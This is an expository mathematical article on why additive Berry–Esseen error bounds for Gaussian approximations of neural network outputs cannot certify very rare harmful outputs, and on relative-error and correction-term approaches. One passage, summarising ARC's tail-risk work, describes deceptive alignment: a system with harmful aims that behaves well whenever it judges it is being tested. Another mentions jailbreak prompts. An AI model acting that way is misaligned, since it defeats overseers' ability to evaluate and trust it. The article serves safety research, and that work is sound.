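# Why additive Berry–Esseen error says nothing about rare neural network outputs, and what relative-error bounds can do instead

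## Gaussian approximation of network outputs and two ways to measure its error

A Gaussian approximation of a neural network replaces the true probability distribution of one of its outputs with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance. Only those two numbers are needed, and for networks with random weights the approximation becomes exact as the layers grow infinitely wide. Real layers are finite, so some error remains, which can be measured as either the difference or the ratio between an event's true probability and its Gaussian probability. The choice hardly matters for an event that happens a third of the time, but for one that happens once in a billion times, it determines whether a theorem is informative about the event at all. Most of the harmful outputs that worry AI safety researchers are rare events of this kind.

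### The network and the event

The simplest architecture is the fully connected network. Favaro, Hanin and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative CLTs in Deep Neural Networks*, define it layer by layer (a CLT is a central limit theorem). The first layer turns a list of input numbers u into z⁽¹⁾ = A⁽¹⁾u + b⁽¹⁾, and each later layer computes

z⁽ℓ⁾ = A⁽ℓ⁾σ(z⁽ℓ⁻¹⁾) + b⁽ℓ⁾.

The entries of the matrices A are the weights, the vectors b are the biases, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. A common choice is the ReLU, max(z, 0). Each entry of an intermediate layer is a hidden unit, and the number of units in a hidden layer is its width, n. The last layer gives the output, which may have many entries, but we need to follow only one, the score f(u).

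A harmful event then takes the form f(u) > t, meaning that the score exceeds a threshold. For example, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies the event that a language model picks one particular target token (a word or piece of a word) as its next output. The model gives every token a raw score, called a logit, and picks the token with the highest, so the event occurs when the target's logit minus the largest competing logit is above zero. For a harm that is harder to define precisely, one can attach a second network that scores how dangerous the first one's output is. The two together form a larger network with one score. Language models use the transformer, a more elaborate architecture than the fully connected one, but the theory is most complete for fully connected networks.

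To compare the score with a Gaussian, we subtract its mean m and divide by its standard deviation s. The standardised output W has mean 0 and variance 1, and the threshold t becomes x = (t − m)/s, the number of standard deviations by which t exceeds the mean. The Gaussian approximation replaces P(W > x) with the Gaussian tail P(Z > x), where Z is a standard normal variable.

### Why a sum over many units is nearly Gaussian

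Take a network with one hidden layer and no biases:

f(u) = (1/√n) [a₁σ(w₁·u) + a₂σ(w₂·u) + … + aₙσ(wₙ·u)].

When the input u is fixed and all the weights are drawn independently at random, with the output weights a having mean 0 and variance 1, the score is a sum of n independent terms with the same distribution and mean zero. The factor 1/√n keeps the variance of the sum the same at every width. By the central limit theorem, the distribution of the sum approaches a Gaussian as n grows, whatever distribution the terms share, provided its variance is finite.

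Cumulants show how this happens. These numbers, κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, …, describe the shape of a distribution. The first is the mean and the second is the variance. For a standardised variable, the third is the skewness, which measures lopsidedness, and the fourth is the excess kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails are compared with a Gaussian's. The Gaussian is the only distribution whose cumulants beyond the second are all zero. The cumulants of independent variables add, and multiplying a variable by c multiplies its k-th cumulant by cᵏ. The k-th cumulant of the score is therefore n · n^(−k/2) = n^(1−k/2) times that of a single term. This factor is 1 for k = 2, 1/√n for k = 3 and 1/n for k = 4, and it shrinks even faster for higher k.

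With ReLU units and Gaussian weights, a single term is far from Gaussian. It equals exactly zero half the time, and its standardised fourth cumulant is 15. The whole score's standardised fourth cumulant is 15/n, which at width 256 is about 0.06, small but not zero. The argument controls each cumulant only as n grows, and at a fixed width, cumulants of every order contribute to the far tail.

Deeper networks need one more step, because the units of a second hidden layer all receive the same first layer and so are not independent. Suppose the weights into a layer are Gaussian with variance C_W/n and the biases Gaussian with variance C_b. Given the values in the layer below, each unit is exactly Gaussian, with variance C_b plus C_W times the average of σ(z)² over that layer. This average varies between draws of the weights, but it converges to a constant as the layer widens. Favaro and colleagues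 state the general result, which several earlier groups had proved. For any fixed depth and any σ that satisfies mild smoothness and growth conditions, the network tends to a Gaussian process, meaning that its scores at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. The limiting variance follows a recursion from layer to layer. For ReLU without biases, each step multiplies the variance by C_W/2, so C_W = 2 is a standard choice because it keeps the variance constant with depth.

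### Random weights and random inputs

So far, probabilities have been over draws of the weights, with the input fixed. This is the random-weight setting. In the random-input setting, the network is fixed and its score varies over draws of the input. Physicists call averages over the weights annealed and averages over inputs to a fixed network quenched.

A tiny network shows the difference between the two. Its input is a single number u and its score is a₁ReLU(w₁u) + a₂ReLU(w₂u), where each of the four weights is +1 or −1, so there are 16 such networks. If u = 1 and the weights are chosen by coin flips, the score exceeds 1.5 only when all four weights are +1, so the random-weight probability is 1/16.

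The figure of 1/16 does not describe either of the following networks, which have fixed weights and an input u drawn from a standard normal. In the first, w₁ = 1, w₂ = −1 and both output weights are +1, so the score is the absolute value of u, which exceeds 1.5 with probability 0.13. In the second, both input weights are +1 and the output weights are +1 and −1, so the two units cancel and the score is zero on every input.

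Increasing the width does not remove the gap. In the same one-hidden-layer ReLU network, now with high-dimensional Gaussian inputs, the average score over inputs depends on the weights drawn, and differences in this average account for 1/π, about 32%, of the random-weight variance. If the threshold is three random-weight standard deviations and the remaining variation is treated as Gaussian, a network whose average lies one standard deviation of these averages above zero crosses the threshold on about 1 input in 630. A network whose average lies equally far below zero crosses it on about 1 input in 126,000. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) reports a spread of this sort in experiments on random ReLU networks of width 256 (an MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a fully connected network). The probability that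 an output unit exceeded 3 over Gaussian inputs varied enough between networks to fill seven bins, each a factor of ten wide, even though the architecture was always the same.

Most of the theorems treat the weights as random, but safety questions concern random inputs, because a company deploys one particular network and users supply the inputs. Wu and colleagues observe that the literature on wide random networks deals "almost exclusively" with fixed inputs and random weights. That focus is reasonable because networks start training with random weights, and the theorems describe them at that stage. But training then selects the weights, so the trained network is no longer a typical draw from the initial distribution.

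### Additive and relative error

Let p be the true probability of an event and q an approximation to it. The additive error is the absolute difference |p − q|. The relative error is p/q − 1.

The Kolmogorov distance is the usual measure of additive error for a whole distribution. It is the largest value of |P(W ≤ x) − P(Z ≤ x)| over all thresholds x. Since P(W > x) = 1 − P(W ≤ x), this distance also bounds the additive error in every upper-tail probability. The Berry–Esseen theorem bounds the Kolmogorov distance by a constant divided by √n for sums of independent terms. Favaro and colleagues bound the total variation distance, a stricter additive measure that takes the largest error over all events, not only thresholds.

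Suppose a harmful output has a true probability of one in a million and an approximation puts it at zero. The additive error is only 0.000001, but relative to the true probability, the error is −100%. Approximating a true probability of 0.300001 as 0.3 gives the same additive error, with a relative error of about three parts in a million.

The −100% comes from dividing by the true probability. If we divide by the approximation instead, as in the definition above, an approximation of zero has no finite relative error. Theorems about Gaussian tails divide by P(Z > x) because it is known and never zero. The two conventions nearly agree when the ratio of the two probabilities is close to 1.

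Researchers face the same choice when scoring estimates of the probabilities of rare outputs. Wu and Hilton reject squared error because mistakes about small probabilities barely affect it. They instead use the Itakura–Saito loss, p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, where p is the true probability and q the estimate. Because this loss depends only on the ratio p/q, it is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high, however small p is. Under squared error, the overestimate is a hundred times worse than the underestimate.

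The Itakura–Saito loss is infinite when the estimate is exactly zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, treat this as a practical defect because several estimators do return zero, and they propose a loss that stays finite there. They still require equal relative errors to be penalized about equally, however rare the event. They also let the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates, which can hide a real failure, than overestimates, which can raise a false alarm.

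Gaussian tails shrink so fast that a few standard deviations span the whole range of interest:

| Threshold x | Gaussian tail P(Z > x) | About one in | Expected number in a billion draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.35 × 10⁻³ | 741 | 1,350,000 |
| 4 | 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ | 31,600 | 31,700 |
| 5 | 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.5 million | 287 |
| 6 | 9.87 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.01 billion | 1 |

For large x the tail probability is close to e^(−x²/2)/(x√(2π)), which is always slightly too high (by under 3% at x = 6). Because x is squared in the exponent, a small change in x changes the tail probability a lot. If the true standard deviation is 5% larger than the assumed one, a threshold placed at 6 standard deviations is actually at 5.71, and the probability of exceeding it is more than five times what the table gives. Near the centre of the distribution, the same error would hardly change the probability.

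### Why very small probabilities matter

The most obvious reason rare outputs matter is scale. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, according to an OpenAI figure reported by the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ in *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026). *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) compares the billions of queries that deployed models process each day with the hundreds or thousands in a typical evaluation. If each query fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in N queries is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

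At a billion queries a day, a failure probability of p = 10⁻⁹ per query gives a 63% chance of at least one failure each day. With p = 10⁻¹², the chance is 0.1% a day and about 31% over a year. With p = 10⁻¹⁵, it is about 0.04% over a year. An evaluation of a thousand queries would almost certainly find no failures in any of these cases. A guarantee that p is below one in a million would hold in all three, but also for a model that fails several hundred times a day. Wu and Hilton note that when the probability is far below one over the number of samples, the observed frequency is almost always zero, so sampling cannot distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰.

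Wu and Hilton stress that the input distribution can also shift and make rare inputs much more common, especially when an adversary chooses the shift, as with "jailbreak" prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. If no input becomes more than r times as frequent as before, the failure probability rises at most r-fold. With r = 100,000, a failure probability of 10⁻¹² stays at or below 10⁻⁷, while one of 10⁻⁶ may rise to 10%. The size of shift that a network can tolerate therefore depends on the ratio between the acceptable failure probability and the true one, which an additive bound does not determine. A jailbreak that spreads among users may exceed any r one had planned for, and a small failure probability under the old inputs then gives little assurance about the new ones.

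The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, makes the fullest case for studying such probabilities in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*. The paper describes a hypothetical AI engineering assistant that should never propose an action causing large-scale harm, and a catastrophe detector that flags such proposals. The goal is to estimate the probability that a random project description leads to a flagged proposal. In adversarial training, the standard remedy, a red team searches for inputs that trigger the detector, and the model is then trained on those inputs. This can do nothing about inputs the team fails to find. ARC therefore suggests treating the red team as a random process that produces inputs and estimating how likely it is to succeed, even if it has not succeeded yet.

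ARC is most concerned about deceptive alignment, in which a system with harmful aims behaves well whenever it judges that it is being tested. Such a system would probably sometimes mistake a test for real deployment, so its probability of taking a catastrophic action during testing would be tiny but still far higher than a benign system's. Sampling would find no catastrophic actions from either system. The difference between the two probabilities would be negligible but their ratio would be enormous, so only a method sensitive to the ratio could tell the systems apart. An estimate that is off by a factor of a hundred would still be good enough when the probabilities are many powers of ten apart. This argument assumes that the detector has some chance of catching the harmful action, and that testers can reproduce any signal the system could use to recognize real deployment. ARC discusses the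 weaknesses of both assumptions.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also gives an example of estimating a probability too small to measure by sampling. Suppose that the detector fires only when an action is extreme in 20 directions at once, and that the feature behind each direction is active on 1 input in 100. Multiplying gives (1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰, which assumes that the features are independent. If all 20 were always active together, the true probability would be 1/100, and the estimate would be too small by a factor of 10³⁸, though its additive error would be only about 0.01. The figure 10⁻⁴⁰ is therefore an unproved estimate, whereas a certificate would be a proved bound on the probability for the given network. ARC aims for estimates because computing such probabilities accurately is at least NP-hard in general, and no known algorithm can do that efficiently.

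## The Berry–Esseen bound and the smallest probability it can certify

The Berry–Esseen theorem, published independently by Andrew Berry in 1941 and Carl-Gustav Esseen in 1942, is the standard way to certify a Gaussian approximation. It bounds the error at every finite width, whereas the central limit theorem describes only the limit of infinite width. But because the error it bounds is additive, there is a smallest tail probability it can certify, which at a width of 10,000 is at best about one in 200.

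### The theorem and its constant

Let X₁, …, Xₙ be independent terms with the same distribution, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let W = (X₁ + … + Xₙ)/√n. Write β for the average of |X|³, the third absolute moment of a single term. If β is finite, then for every threshold x and every n,

|P(W ≤ x) − P(Z ≤ x)| ≤ Cβ/√n,

where C is a constant that depends on neither n nor the distribution of the terms. In the random-weight setting, a network with one hidden layer and no biases is a sum of this kind. Each X is then the contribution of one hidden unit, rescaled to variance 1.

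The factor β grows when single terms are occasionally very large. Shevtsova (2011) points out in *On the absolute constants in the Berry–Esseen type inequalities* that β is never below 1. It equals 1 only for a fair coin flip between +1 and −1, so the theorem gives its smallest bound in that case. For ReLU units with Gaussian weights, a short calculation gives β = 8√2/π, or about 3.6.

Esseen's original value for C was 7.59. Shevtsova's 2011 paper reduced it to 0.4748, and Shevtsova (2013), in *On the absolute constants in the Berry–Esseen inequality*, reduced it to 0.4690, which remains the best value proved for all n. If the terms are independent but have different distributions, the constant is 0.5583. An online table, *The Berry–Esseen constant*, also lists a version from the 2013 work that is better for large β. It replaces Cβ with 0.3031(β + 0.646), which gives 1.29 instead of 1.69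 for the ReLU network.

There is little room left to lower C. Esseen showed in 1956 that it cannot be smaller than 0.4097, and a long-standing conjecture holds that the bound is true with this value for every n. He and Cheng (2026) proved the conjecture for all n above roughly 2e^(10¹⁷), a number with more than 10¹⁶ digits, in *The Berry-Esseen Constant Conjecture is Eventually True*. The conjecture is still open for smaller n, but they quote an earlier bound by Shevtsova, 0.4097β/√n + 3β²/n, that comes close to it at ordinary widths.

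Coin flips show why the rate 1/√n cannot improve in general. Suppose n is even and each term is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The sum is zero with probability close to 0.798/√n. By symmetry, P(W ≤ 0) is one half plus half of that, or about 0.5 + 0.399/√n. The Gaussian value is 0.5, so the error is about 0.399/√n, which is 85% of what the theorem allows. Esseen's worst case is a slightly biased coin, where each term equals 1 − p with probability p and −p otherwise, with p about 0.419 (Pinelis, 2013, *On the nonuniform Berry–Esseen bound*).

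The error can shrink faster when the terms of the sum are smoother. For random networks with Gaussian weights, Favaro and colleagues prove a rate of 1/n, which changes the numbers below but not the argument.

### From a distance to a tail probability

Suppose that a theorem guarantees a Kolmogorov distance of at most d. The true tail probability then satisfies

max(0, P(Z > x) − d) ≤ P(W > x) ≤ P(Z > x) + d.

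The zero on the left is there because a probability cannot be negative. At width 10,000 with β = 1, the constant 0.4690 gives d = 0.00469:

| Threshold x | Gaussian tail P(Z > x) | Lowest possible true tail | Highest possible true tail | Highest divided by Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.159 | 0.154 | 0.163 | 1.03 |
| 2 | 0.0228 | 0.0181 | 0.0274 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.00135 | 0 | 0.0060 | 4.5 |
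| 4 | 0.0000317 | 0 | 0.0047 | 149 |
| 6 | 0.000000001 | 0 | 0.0047 | 4.8 million |

At one standard deviation, the theorem places the tail probability within 3% of the Gaussian value. The lower bound on the tail probability reaches zero at about x = 2.6, where the Gaussian tail equals d. For any higher threshold, the theorem cannot rule out a tail probability of zero.

An additive bound therefore gives some information about rare outputs. At a threshold of 6, it rules out a harmful output that occurs 1% of the time. But it cannot distinguish between probabilities below d, so true values of 10⁻³, 10⁻⁹, 10⁻²⁰ and zero all satisfy the inequality.

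### The same assurance from sampling

Drawing N independent samples and seeing no harmful output gives a similar cap without any theorem. If each sample is harmful with probability p, the chance that all N are clean is (1 − p)ᴺ, which falls below 5% once p exceeds roughly 3/N. So N clean samples rule out any probability above roughly 3/N with 95% confidence. A cap of 0.00469 takes about 640 clean samples.

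At width 10,000, even with the most favourable β, the theorem gives about as much assurance as 640 clean samples. Shevtsova's two-term bound lowers the cap to 0.0044, equivalent to about 680 samples. For the ReLU network with Gaussian weights, the cap is 0.0129, equivalent to 230 samples. At width 256, the cap for the same network is 0.08, equivalent to 36 samples.

The theorem holds with certainty, while sampling leaves a 5% chance of a wrong conclusion. But sampling requires no assumption about the network, and it works as well for a fixed network with random inputs as for random weights. The classical theorem does not cover a fixed network with random inputs, because all the hidden units receive the same input and their contributions are not independent.

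The cap from sampling also falls faster. Ten times as many samples lower it tenfold, but lowering the theorem's cap tenfold requires a hundred times the width. Someone who wants more assurance about an existing model can run more samples, but cannot increase its width n without changing the model.

Certifying a probability of p with the theorem requires a width of at least (0.469/p)², even when the threshold is so high that the Gaussian tail is negligible. For one in a billion, this is 2.2 × 10¹⁷ hidden units. If each unit had a single output weight stored in two bytes, the output weights alone would fill 440 petabytes. Sampling would need about three billion draws without the rare output occurring, which is a lot of computation but not unreasonable.

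A better constant would barely change this. Lowering C from 7.59 to 0.4690 took seventy years and reduced the required width by a factor of about 260. Another reduction of that size is impossible because C cannot fall below Esseen's lower limit of 0.4097, and even at that limit the required width is 1.7 × 10¹⁷.

### One extra unit

A simple construction shows that even a cleverer proof could not extract more from the distance d. It uses the random-input setting and applies to any additive bound someone might prove for a particular network.

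Take a network whose inputs include a standard normal coordinate u₁, and let W be its standardised score. Harm means W > 6. First make the network safe by passing its score through one more ReLU unit:

W_safe = 6 − ReLU(6 − W).

This leaves every score up to 6 unchanged and lowers anything higher to exactly 6, so the harmful event has probability zero. Now add a single hidden unit that reads only u₁:

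W_unsafe = W_safe + 1000 · ReLU(u₁ − 6).

When u₁ is at most 6, the new unit outputs zero and the two scores are equal. When u₁ is 6.01, the unit adds 10 to the score, which is almost always enough to push the score past the threshold. If the original score is close to Gaussian and nearly independent of u₁, the harmful event now has a probability of about 9.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. This is slightly less than P(u₁ > 6) = 9.87 × 10⁻¹⁰, because when u₁ is just above 6 the unit adds too little to push the score past the threshold.

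The two scores differ only when u₁ > 6, so the probability of any event differs between them by at most 9.87 × 10⁻¹⁰. By the triangle inequality, their Kolmogorov distances from the Gaussian differ by no more than that. Both scores use the original network's mean and standard deviation for scaling, and the extra unit adds only about 0.00005 to the variance. If d bounds the safe network's distance, then d + 9.87 × 10⁻¹⁰ bounds the unsafe network's. A method that uses only the distance must therefore give essentially the same answer for both networks, although one never causes harm and the other does.

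The construction also works with biases other than −6. A bias of −4 makes the new unit active on one input in 31,600, and a bias of −3 makes it active on one in 741. If the safe network's true distance is at most d/2, one can add a unit that is active with any probability up to d/2 and still satisfy the bound d. The same guarantee is therefore compatible with every harm probability from zero to nearly d/2, however the bound was proved.

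A theorem about a narrower class of networks could exclude the extra unit by assumption, but the Berry–Esseen theorem's assumptions are too weak to exclude a similar problem in the random-weight setting. For example, a sum could have 10,000 independent terms, each a fair coin flip between +1 and −1, except that with probability 2.9 × 10⁻⁹ it equals 700. The large value raises β from 1 to about 2 and the cap on the error from 0.0047 to 0.0080. The probability that at least one term takes the large value is about one in 34,000. When one does, it adds 700/√10,000 = 7 to the standardised sum, which then exceeds 6 about 84% of the time.

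The probability of exceeding 6 is therefore about one in 41,000, or 25,000 times the Gaussian tail. Without the large value, it would be close to one in a billion. The terms are independent and identically distributed with a modest third moment, so they meet every condition of the theorem. Random weights with a heavy-tailed distribution can produce sums like this.

### Total variation and Wasserstein distance

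Results on random networks often use distances other than Kolmogorov's. *Wide neural networks with general weights* (Celli, 2026) bounds the error for deep, fully connected networks whose weights need not be Gaussian. The weights must be independent with enough finite moments, the biases must be Gaussian with nonzero variance, and the activation function must be Lipschitz, meaning that its slope is bounded. For one fixed input, Celli obtains explicit bounds of order 1/√n in both total variation and Wasserstein distance. This extends the Berry–Esseen rate to networks whose scores are not sums of independent terms. The bounds still vanish if the depth grows with the width, up to the order of the cube root of log n.

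A bound on the total variation distance is stronger than one on the Kolmogorov distance, but it gives the same interval for the event W > x. The extra unit also changes the total variation distance by less than one in a billion, because the argument above applies to every event, not only thresholds.

For several inputs at once, Celli uses the convex distance, which is the largest additive error over convex sets of outputs. This distance lies between the Kolmogorov and total variation distances and has the same limitation.

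Wasserstein distance looks different because it is defined using averages rather than probabilities of events. It is the smallest possible average of |W − Z| over all the ways W and Z can depend on each other. Equivalently, it is the largest difference between the averages of h(W) and h(Z) over all functions h whose slope stays between −1 and 1.

To turn it into a statement about tails, take a function that is 0 below x − s, rises in a straight line to 1 at x, and stays at 1 from there on. Its slope is 1/s, so if the Wasserstein distance is at most w, its averages under W and Z differ by at most w/s. The function is at least 1 whenever W > x, and it is positive only above x − s. Hence

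P(W > x) ≤ P(Z > x − s) + w/s.

Here w/s takes the place of d. A larger s reduces w/s but includes more of the Gaussian tail. With w = 0.01 and x = 6, s ≈ 2.65 gives the smallest upper bound, 0.0042, which is more than four million times the Gaussian tail. The corresponding lower bound, P(Z > x + s) − w/s, is negative for any useful s, so it again does not rule out a probability of zero.

Wasserstein distance depends on how far the score moves as well as how often, so it is somewhat more sensitive to the extra unit. The unit adds 1000 · ReLU(u₁ − 6), which averages 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, so the distance changes by at most that much. This is 160 times the change in total variation, but tiny compared with any bound of order 1/√n at a realistic width.

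### The non-uniform bound

The Berry–Esseen bound is the same at every threshold, although the coin-flip example reaches it near the centre of the distribution, not in the tail. S. V. Nagaev in 1965 and A. Bikelis in 1966 proved a version that shrinks as the threshold rises, Nagaev for terms with the same distribution and Bikelis for independent terms in general:

|P(W > x) − P(Z > x)| ≤ Kβ / ((1 + x³)√n).

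The bound shrinks too slowly for rare events, because it falls like 1/x³ while the Gaussian tail falls roughly like e^(−x²/2).

The constant K is also much larger than C. Pinelis traces K from a first explicit value above 1,955 down to about 26 for identically distributed terms, and finds errors in two papers that claimed further improvements. *Lower bounds for the constants in non-uniform estimates* (Shevtsova, 2020) gives the current best values as 17.36 for identically distributed terms and 21.82 in general. With K = 17.36, the non-uniform bound is worse than the ordinary one for every threshold below 3.3 standard deviations.

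The best possible K is somewhere between 1.0135 and 17.36. The lower limit comes from Pinelis, who takes a "sum" of one term that is positive with probability 0.08 and negative otherwise. The gap leaves room for progress, so it is worth checking what the best conceivable constant would achieve. For width 10,000 and β = 1, the additive errors allowed by each bound are:

| Threshold x | Gaussian tail | Ordinary bound | Non-uniform, K = 17.36 | Non-uniform, K = 1.0135 |
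|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.35 × 10⁻³ | 4.7 × 10⁻³ | 6.2 × 10⁻³ | 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 4 | 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.7 × 10⁻³ | 2.7 × 10⁻³ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 5 | 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.7 × 10⁻³ | 1.4 × 10⁻³ | 8.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 6 | 9.87 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.7 × 10⁻³ | 8.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ |

At 6 standard deviations, the non-uniform bound is about six times tighter than the ordinary one. It is as informative as about 3,700 clean samples, compared with 640 for the ordinary bound. But it is still 810,000 times the Gaussian tail, and the lower limit on the true probability is still zero. Even if someone proved the bound with the ideal constant, K = 1.0135, it would be 47,000 times the Gaussian tail. Reducing the bound at this threshold to one in a billion would require a width of 6.4 × 10¹⁵ with the present constant and 2 × 10¹³ with the ideal one.

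The error bound cannot decay faster than 1/x³ under the same assumptions. Shevtsova cites a result of G. P. Chistyakov showing that, in the worst case, the error multiplied by x³ and divided by β/√n tends to 1 far out in the tail.

The cube comes from the third moment. For a single term, Markov's inequality gives P(|X| > x√n) ≤ β/(x√n)³. The chance that at least one of the n terms is this large is at most n times that, or β/(x³√n), which for large x is the non-uniform bound without its constant. Nagaev's proof, as Pinelis outlines it, starts by cutting off such large terms and then handles the remaining sum with sharper methods. The cut-off has to allow for the terms that occasionally equal 700, because one of them can push the whole sum past the threshold by itself. A finite third moment guarantees only that the probability of this is at most of order 1/x³.

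A bound close to the Gaussian tail therefore needs a stronger assumption about the individual terms of the sum. Cramér's theorem uses such an assumption to control the ratio P(W > x)/P(Z > x). This is why Zhang (2019), in *Cramér-type moderate deviation of normal approximation for exchangeable pairs*, associates Berry–Esseen bounds with absolute error and Cramér-type results with relative error.

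## Faster rates and correction terms for random networks

Faster additive rates let us certify smaller probabilities, but a smallest certifiable probability remains at every order, so they don't replace control of the ratio. For networks with Gaussian weights, recent theorems lower the error from order 1/√n to 1/n, and correction terms lower it to 1/n², 1/n³ and beyond. At width n = 256, if the unknown constants are close to 1, the first correction lowers the smallest certifiable probability from about 1 in 256 to about 1 in 65,000.

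### A Gaussian with a random variance

All these results build on the earlier observation that, with a fixed input and Gaussian weights, each unit is exactly Gaussian given the layer below, with a variance that changes from one draw of the weights to the next. The standardised output is therefore

W = √V · Z,

where V is a random variance with mean 1 that depends on the last hidden layer, and Z is a standard normal independent of V. If V were constant, W would be exactly Gaussian, so all of the non-Gaussianity comes from the fluctuation of V.

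For one hidden layer of ReLU units without biases, scaled as √2 max(z, 0) to keep the variance constant, V is an average of n independent terms with mean 1 and variance 5. V therefore has variance 5/n, and its standard deviation is 0.14 at width 256 and 0.022 at width 10,000. The fourth moment of W is 3 times the mean of V², so the fourth cumulant of W is 3Var(V) = 15/n, which matches the earlier cumulant calculation.

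Given V = v, the probability that W exceeds x is P(Z > x/√v). At width 256 and x = 6, a draw with V two standard deviations above its mean has about 57 times the Gaussian tail probability, while a draw with V equally far below has about 1/1,300 of it, so the high draws dominate the average over V.

### Why the error is 1/n

V typically deviates from 1 by about 1/√n, but the resulting error in a probability is only of order 1/n. The true probability is an average over V, and in that average the effects of upward and downward deviations cancel to first order. The largest remaining effect is proportional to the average squared deviation.

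Favaro and colleagues prove this for one output at one input, at any fixed depth. The total variation distance from the Gaussian is at most C/n, where C does not depend on the width. They also prove that when the Gaussian has the same variance as the network's output, the distance is at least C₀/n for some positive C₀, so the rate cannot be improved.

They give no numerical values for the constants. For the one-hidden-layer ReLU network, a direct calculation of the leading term gives a Kolmogorov distance of about 0.34/n and a total variation distance of about 0.88/n. At width 256, the Kolmogorov distance is about 0.0013, about one-sixtieth of the Berry–Esseen bound of 0.08. These figures are large-n approximations, not proved bounds at width 256, but they suggest that constants near 1 are realistic for a shallow network.

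### Several outputs, whole functions and other weights

Whether a language model picks a particular token depends on many logits at once. The set of logit vectors for which it does is convex, so a bound on the convex distance applies directly. For any finite collection of inputs and outputs, Favaro and colleagues bound the convex distance by a constant times 1/√n, and they conjecture that the true rate is 1/n. The constant is a serious obstacle in practice, because their estimate of it for a single input grows like the number of outputs to the power 53/24, which is a factor above 10¹⁰ for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. They regard such exponents as artifacts of the proof technique.

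They also compare the entire random function with a Gaussian process over a ball of inputs. The rate is 1/√n when the comparison uses only very smooth test functions, and n^(−1/8) in Wasserstein-type distances. At the second rate, halving the error requires a network 256 times as wide.

*Entropic bounds for conditionally Gaussian vectors and applications to neural networks* (Celli and Peccati, 2025) proves the conjectured 1/n rate for any finite set of inputs, in the stricter total variation distance. The result requires the limiting covariance matrix to be invertible. For a continuous, non-polynomial activation function, the matrix is invertible if the inputs are distinct and the network has random biases. Without biases, no input may be a multiple of another.

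Their method is interesting here because it goes through relative entropy, the average under the network's distribution of the logarithm of the ratio between the two densities. Under extra conditions, which hold for example for one input when the network has random biases, they bound the relative entropy D itself, and the bound is of order 1/n². Recording only whether the output exceeds x cannot increase relative entropy. With p for the true tail probability and q for the Gaussian one, this means

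p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ D.

If D is 1/n² at width 256, then at x = 6 the true probability is at most about 2.3 × 10⁻⁶. The total variation bound of 1/n gives only 0.0039, so converting entropy to total variation loses much of the information about the tail. But even the entropy bound is about 2,300 times the Gaussian tail. It also allows p = 0, because the left side is then almost exactly q, which is far below D. As the threshold rises, the upper bound on p falls only roughly as 1/x².

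Faster rates depend on the last layer having Gaussian weights. With other weights, the score given the last hidden layer is a sum of independent non-Gaussian terms, and the error is again the classical 1/√n. Celli's bounds for general weights have this rate. *Universality in Deep Neural Networks* (Giovagnini, Kotitsas and Romito, 2026) proves the same rate in total variation by a different method, which replaces the weights with Gaussian ones of the same mean and variance, one layer at a time, and adds up the errors. It assumes Gaussian biases, Gaussian first-layer weights and an activation function with three bounded derivatives, which excludes ReLU. The other weights need only a finite third moment, which allows very rare, very large values, like the terms that occasionally equal 700 in the earlier example.

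Balasubramanian and Ross (2026), in *Finite-Dimensional Gaussian Approximation for Deep Neural Networks*, drop the condition on the covariance matrix and allow any Lipschitz activation function, but their rate is much slower. For k hidden layers of width comparable to n, their bound on the Wasserstein distance is of order n to the power −(1/6)ᵏ, up to an arbitrarily small loss in the exponent. With three hidden layers the exponent is −1/216, so at a width of 10,000 this factor is still about 0.96. They attribute the slow rate to their method and say the best possible exponent is presumably −1/2.

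### The fourth-order correction

Because of the lower bound of Favaro and colleagues, an error below order 1/n requires a different approximation. An Edgeworth expansion supplies one by multiplying the Gaussian density by a polynomial that accounts for the higher cumulants. Nica and Ortmann (2026), in *Para-Gaussian Approximations of Random Deep Neural Networks*, study the first such correction for random networks. For one output and one input, standardised to variance 1, the corrected density is

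φ(x) [1 + (κ₄/24)(x⁴ − 6x² + 3)],

where φ is the standard normal density and κ₄ is the fourth cumulant of the output. The polynomial x⁴ − 6x² + 3 is the fourth Hermite polynomial, He₄. In general Heₖ is what remains after differentiating φ k times, dividing by φ and fixing the sign. Nica and Ortmann call the corrected distribution para-Gaussian. It adds probability near zero and far out, and removes some in between, from about 0.74 to 2.33 standard deviations on each side. Its mean and variance are those of the standard normal, and its fourth cumulant is κ₄.

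The proof is a Taylor expansion in the random variance. Let h be any bounded function of the output, for example the function that is 1 when the output exceeds x and 0 otherwise. Write Δ = V − 1 for the fluctuation, and let g(t) be the average of h under a Gaussian with variance 1 + tΔ. Then g(0) is the plain Gaussian answer and g(1) is the exact answer given the hidden layer. Expanding g(1) around t = 0 and averaging over Δ gives four kinds of terms:

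- g(0), which is the Gaussian approximation.
- g′(0), which is proportional to Δ and averages to zero.
- ½g″(0), which is proportional to Δ² and averages to a term of order 1/n.
- The third-order term and the remainder, which average to order 1/n².

The Hermite polynomial comes from the heat equation. The derivative of a Gaussian density with respect to its variance is half its second derivative in x. The second derivative with respect to the variance is therefore a quarter of the fourth derivative in x, which is ¼He₄(x)φ(x). Multiplying by ½Var(V) gives the coefficient Var(V)/8, which equals κ₄/24.

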